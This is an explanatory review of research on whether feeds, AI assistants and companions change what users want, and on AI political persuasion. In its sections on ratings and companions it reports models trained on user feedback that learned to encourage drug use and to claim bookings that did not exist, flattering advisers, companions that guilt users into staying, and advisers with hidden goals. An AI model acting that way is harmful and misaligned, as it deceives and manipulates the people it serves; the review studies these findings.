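The early experiments found almost no effect on users' attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content these users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts or posts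 from like-minded sources, also without a detectable effect on attitudes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of feed on Twitter/X and found that the news people saw changed quickly, while their reported attitudes mostly stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues (2025) exposed people to one-sided recommendations in experiments modelled on YouTube and found that short-term exposure had only limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues group this work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. A short session is also very unlikely to reveal a slow change in taste.

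Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta experiments may have produced null results because they switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years, and its effects might persist. So in the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X that tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. The survey company YouGov recruited US users, of whom 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

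Turning on the algorithm made users' attitudes more conservative. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) did not change.

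Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If switching it off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD, but it rose by 0.02 SD. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance.

That evidence is weaker than showing that the same people changed and failed to change back. The people who switched the algorithm on were a different group from those who switched it off, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as a desire for control.

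The change in users' attitudes may also persist partly because of the accounts they follow. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts continue to appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher in these users' chronological feeds than in those of users who had never switched. If this continued exposure sustains the change, users who unfollowed these accounts might gradually return to their earlier views.

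Reordering posts within a feed can also change people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension showed some of them fewer of these posts and others more.

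Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. But the estimates are imprecise, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it gives little evidence of how long the change would last.

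Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as ones that favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. On average, the five alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD, including a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for partisan violence.

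Effects this small count against the idea that feeds greatly change their users, although these experiments could have missed larger effects. The extension in Stray and colleagues' test did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves everyone else's posts as they were, whereas changing a whole platform might alter what people write. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate that a chronological feed would make political debate less segregated across a whole network, even where trials find no change in individuals' polarisation. That estimate depends on the model, however, and concerns who engages with whom more than what people think.

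### Have real feeds changed what people want?

People can feel colder towards a party without changing what they would choose. The closest evidence of a change in choice comes from Gauthier and colleagues' question about policy priorities, because ranking one policy area above another expresses a preference. Their result is some evidence that a real feed changed what people wanted from government. But policy preferences also depend partly on beliefs, and a user who sees more posts about crime may come to think that crime is rising. Gauthier and colleagues did not give participants the crime figures and ask again, so the experiment cannot separate a change in what people wanted from a change in what they believed.

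Following a new account is just as ambiguous. A user may have acquired a taste for conservative activism, or found an activist who says what she already thought. The Effective Altruism Forum post drew the same distinction for YouTube channels.

Milli and colleagues found that users disliked many of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, which suggests that the algorithm had not fully changed their tastes in content to match what it showed them. It may still have changed them partway, since in the invented feed some dissatisfaction remained even after users' wants had moved a long way. Milli and colleagues surveyed users about each feed at only one point in time, so their results cannot show whether tastes had moved.

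There is even less evidence that platforms profit from changing their users. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, attitudes moved in both directions with no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less polarising feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If hostility between parties made users more profitable, reducing it should have reduced the time they spent on X. Engagement rose when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, but the algorithm also picked posts with nearly five times as many likes on average, which could explain the rise without any change in the users.

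A direct test would randomly assign people for several months to one of two recommenders, one trained for the next click and the other for long-run engagement. Everyone would then choose from the same varied menu, with the relevant facts supplied. If the long-run group's choices had moved further towards whatever earned the platform most, that would be good evidence for the incentive that Carroll and colleagues simulated. The test would need a platform's cooperation, because outside researchers can pay people to change a setting or use a browser extension to reorder posts, but they can't retrain the platform's recommender.

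## Do assistants and companions change what their users want?

Outside researchers can test for preference shifts more directly with assistants and companions than with feeds, because they can download a language model, alter how it treats people, and randomly assign thousands of users to different versions for a month. The best such trial found that using a warmer model for a month made people want more AI companionship. Shorter experiments found that flattering advice and slanted writing suggestions change people's judgments, and that people rate flattering advice higher than criticism. It is less certain that companies' models learn to flatter from users' ratings, or that the changes in users last.

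### How ratings become a reward

A feed can count clicks, but the developers of an assistant usually want a reward that reflects how good its answers are. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and usually treats the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

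$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

That last step can amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.4 higher, and an assistant that only maximised the score would flatter every time. Developers usually limit this by penalising the assistant for straying too far from how it wrote before that step.

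Companies can also train assistants on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that these ratings cost nothing, serve commercial interests and let an assistant adapt to each user. To see what could go wrong, they took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and had language models play its users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then used the updated model in the next round.

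In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. Within a few rounds, the therapist chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was claiming to have made bookings that did not exist.

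Not every user would reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to identify those users from their background information, and it gave everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples did little to help, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but the booking agent switched from lying about tickets to talking users out of their trips.

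Most of this manipulation changed users' ratings without changing what they wanted. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the booking customers still wanted their tickets and falsely believed they had them. Only one setting comes close to changing what users wanted. Its users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to nudge them into it because those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. The manipulation also did not depend on planning far ahead, which gives recommenders their incentive to change tastes. Training over up to ten steps of conversation did not make the model noticeably more harmful than training over one or two, though this may only be because the longer training was unstable.

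The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how often real people do so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later examined three large collections of human choices between answers. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

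| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favoured agreement with the user only slightly, and often most when the user was right. But results differed between the collections in the cases that matter most, where users made false claims about moral or personal matters. People favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while people leaned slightly against it in Community Alignment.

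A weak lean could still grow in training, as in the 60% example. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested this on a preference model of the kind used to train Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, for instance by asking it what to do, and collected 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that took over, so the lean did not grow in this test, but the behaviour did not go away either.

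Sycophancy can also come from how answers are judged and from information about the user. Developers increasingly use a language model to judge answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that instructing the judge to reward values such as supportiveness or social harmony made a small model agree inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than instructions that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging about 7 points across 14 models, without further training.

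These results suggest that training on ratings from a product's own users is riskier than training on ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally knows nothing about the particular annotator who will grade it, so it can only learn to please annotators on average. A user's profile and past messages give the model much more information about the person rating it.

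### Advice that people rate highly

People also reward answers that make them less willing to put things right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

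In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. One chatbot treated what they had done as justified and the other treated it as wrong. Afterwards, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that these people rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their own likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher.

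However, the second chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so it was not a neutral adviser. The difference between the groups therefore includes any effect of harsh criticism as well as the effect of flattery. A third group with a balanced adviser would have helped to separate the two. The flattering chatbot's higher ratings are also less surprising because the other chatbot condemned people for a conflict they had described as ambiguous.

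A person's willingness to apologise depends partly on what she wants and partly on who she thinks was at fault. The supportive chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so some participants may have wanted to do right by the other person as much as before but had less reason to think they should apologise. Telling them about the other side might have restored their willingness, but Cheng and colleagues did not try this.

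People can also give high ratings to advisers that deliberately steer them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is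 only scrubland, or get her position wrong when she asks it to write her public comment. It might also pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which is the only one of the three that is a preference shift.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm, using a language model to grade each conversation. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and fewer had severe potential to distort value judgments. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

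In a few cases, users had clearly acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, or had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the December conversations where a user's value judgments had visibly been distorted. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have really changed may see nothing to regret.

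Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those where users had come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgments they disowned, and often said they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users notice it. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, which weakens the comparison. Sharma and colleagues also say the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, in which case the assistant is satisfying a preference rather than creating one.

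### Suggestions that change the writer

An assistant can influence people without giving them advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These people's posts favoured that side more, according to independent judges, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

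That experiment used a model from the GPT-3 generation and a topic that many people have no firm view on. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested slanted suggestions on more contested issues, such as the death penalty, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most did not notice the bias. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

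The failure of the warnings matters because people usually discount a source once they know it is slanted. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an AI assistant spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and extending the ideas on the screen. A writer who starts from her own view can compare a suggestion with it. But if she builds her argument on the suggestion, the argument is partly hers, and a warning about the software gives her little reason to doubt her own reasoning.

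The experiments don't show whether people's values changed or only their beliefs about what a policy does. They also measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, so the change may have faded within days. But unlike trials of political persuasion, they show that a model can influence people without anyone intending to persuade them, because a model that happened to lean one way would produce the same suggestions.

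### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he no longer much enjoys. If AI companions separate wanting from liking, people will keep coming back to them for reasons other than how good they are.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this by varying a model's warmth. They used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding this one to Llama-3.1-70B made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show interest in a relationship with the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. By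 varying the amount, they made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. People rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a second trial, with 1,506 people, a single conversation with a warm version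 had no such effect a month later.

This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI system can cause a preference shift. People were randomly assigned to models, so the result can't be explained by those who already craved company picking the warmer one. They were also asked what they intended to seek, not only how they felt about the model. A month of use increased demand for the product itself, so the shift favours the people who sell companions, as the argument about broken feedback requires.

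The shift is modest, though, and it is in what people said they intended at the end of the experiment, when they were about to lose daily access. It may fade after some time without the model. Some of it may also come from beliefs about AI. After a month with a warm version, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, and someone who thinks a companion has feelings has an extra reason to want one.

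Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen. Both had risen in 45% of participants, but 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of possible dependency. That 23% includes people who used cold versions, and some people would fall into the group by chance because scores fluctuate. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When warm versions were combined with conversations about personal and emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

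Kirk and colleagues also found no lasting benefit to users. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after a conversation but made no detectable difference to their loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, whichever version they used.

The moderately warm version, at +0.5, produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was as warm as their model would have been at about +0.28. Developers tend to collect ratings from single conversations, which is when the warm versions had their biggest advantage. Relying on those ratings could be enough to lead developers to a model that increases demand for companionship.

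An earlier trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in 2025, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked for longer.

Some companion apps also make it harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six platforms by having a GPT model pose as a user, chat with a companion, say goodbye and record the reply, 200 times on each platform. Some replies suggested that the user's departure would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Such replies could keep people talking out of guilt or politeness without changing what they want. A company that judges its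 app by minutes of use would still count the extra time as a success.

### The GPT-4o case

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon began posting examples of it praising foolish or dangerous ideas, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. In a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests seemed to like it.

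On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

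These events can be read as market feedback working. Users complained about a flattering model, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. They then disliked losing a model they valued, and OpenAI restored it. Customers can also resist flattery themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) documents ChatGPT users who noticed sycophancy and blamed it on training or on a business decision to keep people engaged. Some of them stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks.

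The other reading is that by August the product had created the attachment that then protected it. Kirk and colleagues' study makes this plausible. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. People in the month-long trial were about twice as likely to do so as people in the trial where they talked to it once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. If a few minutes each weekday can create attachment, some people who confided in GPT-4o for a year were probably attached to it partly because of how it had treated them. But customers also protest when a shop drops a product they simply like, and nobody has published a count of how many of the August protesters missed a companion rather than a tool.

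The first reading fits April better than August. In April, users had been using the new version for only a few days and could compare it with the previous week's, so their standards had little time to change. By August, many had been using GPT-4o for over a year. Some were probably judging GPT-5 by expectations they had formed while using GPT-4o, so their complaints could not show whether they would have wanted a model like GPT-4o before they used it.

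Even in April, some of the feedback failed. OpenAI needed the public complaints because thumbs ratings and A/B tests had wrongly favoured the update. Users rating responses judged one conversation at a time, whereas people who complained could compare examples and say what was wrong.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o did not stop OpenAI from retiring it in February, which counts against a strong version of the second reading. But the group OpenAI refused was small. Only paying subscribers could still choose the model, so its share among them was higher than the 0.1% figure for all users, but OpenAI could still disappoint them without risking much of its revenue. A business that sells only companionship could less easily disappoint its most attached customers, because they may also provide most of its revenue.

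## How far can AI move political choices?

In trials, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot can move people's answers to a political question by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. In text, leading models are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But most of the change fades within months, and campaigns have trouble getting voters into such conversations. People in these trials seem to respond mainly to claims of fact, so it is unclear whether AI can change what voters care about.

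### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, people first rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "the council should bring back the evening buses", from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the statement. The rest, the control group, chat about something that has nothing to do with politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is

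$$\text{effect} = \text{average final rating (persuaded group)} - \text{average final rating (control group)}$$

usually with an adjustment for where each person started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at 40, the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 10 percentage points, not 12, because ratings can drift when people answer the same question twice.

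An effect of ten points is an average, so everyone might have moved by ten points, or a fifth of them by fifty. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the buses and will probably vote as before, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

### Facts by the dozen

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials of political persuasion by AI, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals did worse than that simple instruction.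 A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

In these trials, giving the model personal information to tailor its arguments added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters this way. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

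Training a system to persuade made more difference. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on past conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This method is close to the trial-and-error persuasion that Christiano imagined in the case of Bob. It added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Models that companies had already tuned heavily gained less than a point on average.

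More persuasive AI tended to be less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. For one version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% with other strategies to 62% when told to pack in facts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

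The false claims do not seem to make the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a campaign that cares only about winning would not need to lie, though it would also have little reason to check its facts.

### Choosing between candidates

Most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about any one of 707 issues, so their choice of president should be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change it. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence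 voters?*.

Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Harris supporters moved less towards Trump, by just over two points according to Smithsonian and 1.51 according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The shifts were about ten points among participants in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) before those countries' 2025 elections. Americans may have moved less because they had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump already. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

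Nature Asia (2025) reports that evidence about policy again worked better than talk about the candidates' characters, and that in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The chatbots had been instructed to be truthful, so two rival campaigns could use the same model in good faith and still spread different amounts of falsehood. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the one on 707 issues, told AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims can mislead by what they leave out.

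The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose. But the researchers measured ratings and voting intentions, and people may not vote the way they say they will in a survey.

### Chatbots against trained persuaders

A chatbot might do well in a trial only because ten minutes of conversation with anyone is persuasive. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI models compete at the same task. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policy positions.

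The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how far they had moved each listener and what the AI would have written in their place.

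| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed, which let it fit more claims into each conversation. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

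In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot that reached voters in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one that reached them months earlier.

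The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Professional fundraisers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

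### Acting against one's own interest

These results bear on a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can do far better than people, as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them with simple automated tools, at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

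The AI beat trained humans by a meaningful margin. But most of the evidence concerns opinions rather than actions, and nobody chose the ten policies for being harmful to the listener. Donating was an action that cost the giver money, but a person who gives 40 pence of an unexpected pound to a children's charity may be doing exactly what she thinks is right, and the fundraisers were asking for the same thing. Nobody in the experiment tried to get her to do something she would regret.

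The humans also worked alone and without the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with prepared arguments could have closed some of the gap in speed, which accounted for most of the AI's lead. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, AI advisers with a hidden objective led people to choose worse options. This comes closer to testing self-interest, but the experiment compared AI advisers with one another and included no trained humans.

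The prediction as written is still untested, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did, because slow typing turned out to be a serious human limitation. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this. When the blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities to their maximum, they replied that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, and not because of biology, so better AI can improve the performance of both sides. That is a fair point about campaign professionals, but it does little to help the voters they are trying to persuade.

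### From a paid trial to a campaign

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered far more than AI in the election cycle of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They also argue that AI did not cause the havoc many commentators had expected.

Their explanation starts with voters, whose party loyalty often forms early in life and shapes how they judge political messages. Campaigns have spent heavily to overcome this, with very little effect. The 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, yet when Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, they estimated an average effect of zero on whom Americans choose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an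 average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. People can change their minds when they trust the source or hear a strong argument, but mass persuasion usually fails when it goes against their incentives, preferences or values.

Simon and Altay also doubt that making falsehoods easier to produce would do much harm. Even without AI, anyone can mislead people by slowing down a video or taking a photograph out of context. People who read a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it fits what they already think, so demand limits its spread more than supply does. Any message also has to compete for voters' attention, and during an election they already get more messages than they can take in.

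Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They placed adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with one, and one version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the bot. In their survey experiments, where people had to engage, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign adverts.

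One study estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video adverts. That comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

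Some of the sceptical case is now dated. Simon and Altay relied on Chen and colleagues for the claim that chatbots are no more persuasive than good existing messages, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Simon and Altay also cited a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. If voters already ask an assistant about the election, nobody needs to buy an advert to start the conversation. The company that runs the assistant would have the influence, because it decides which positions its model will argue for.

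Some evidence from later elections suggests that conversations with AI have begun to reach voters. During the 2025 Portuguese elections, people on X brought Grok, the platform's chatbot, into political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports from 2026 that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to exchange text messages with the public, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports show that AI is being used this way, but they don't measure its effect on voters. To measure that, a campaign would have to randomly choose which voters its chatbot contacts, then compare them with the voters it left alone.

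The lack of obvious AI disruption in the 2024 elections is therefore good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but poor evidence against an effect of one or two points. An effect that small could decide a close race without being detectable in the result. The trials are also a poor guide to its size. Participants were paid for their attention, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the trial with the debaters, and no friends or rival campaigns argued back during the conversation. The average effect of zero that Kalla and Broockman found also included personal contact, so conversation alone is not enough for a campaign to overcome party loyalty.

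### Facts, falsehoods and what voters care about

A chatbot could add ten points to a resident's rating of the council that cut the evening buses. It could do this without changing her preferences, by making true or false claims, or it could shift her preferences by leading her to care less about getting home safely at night and more about low taxes.

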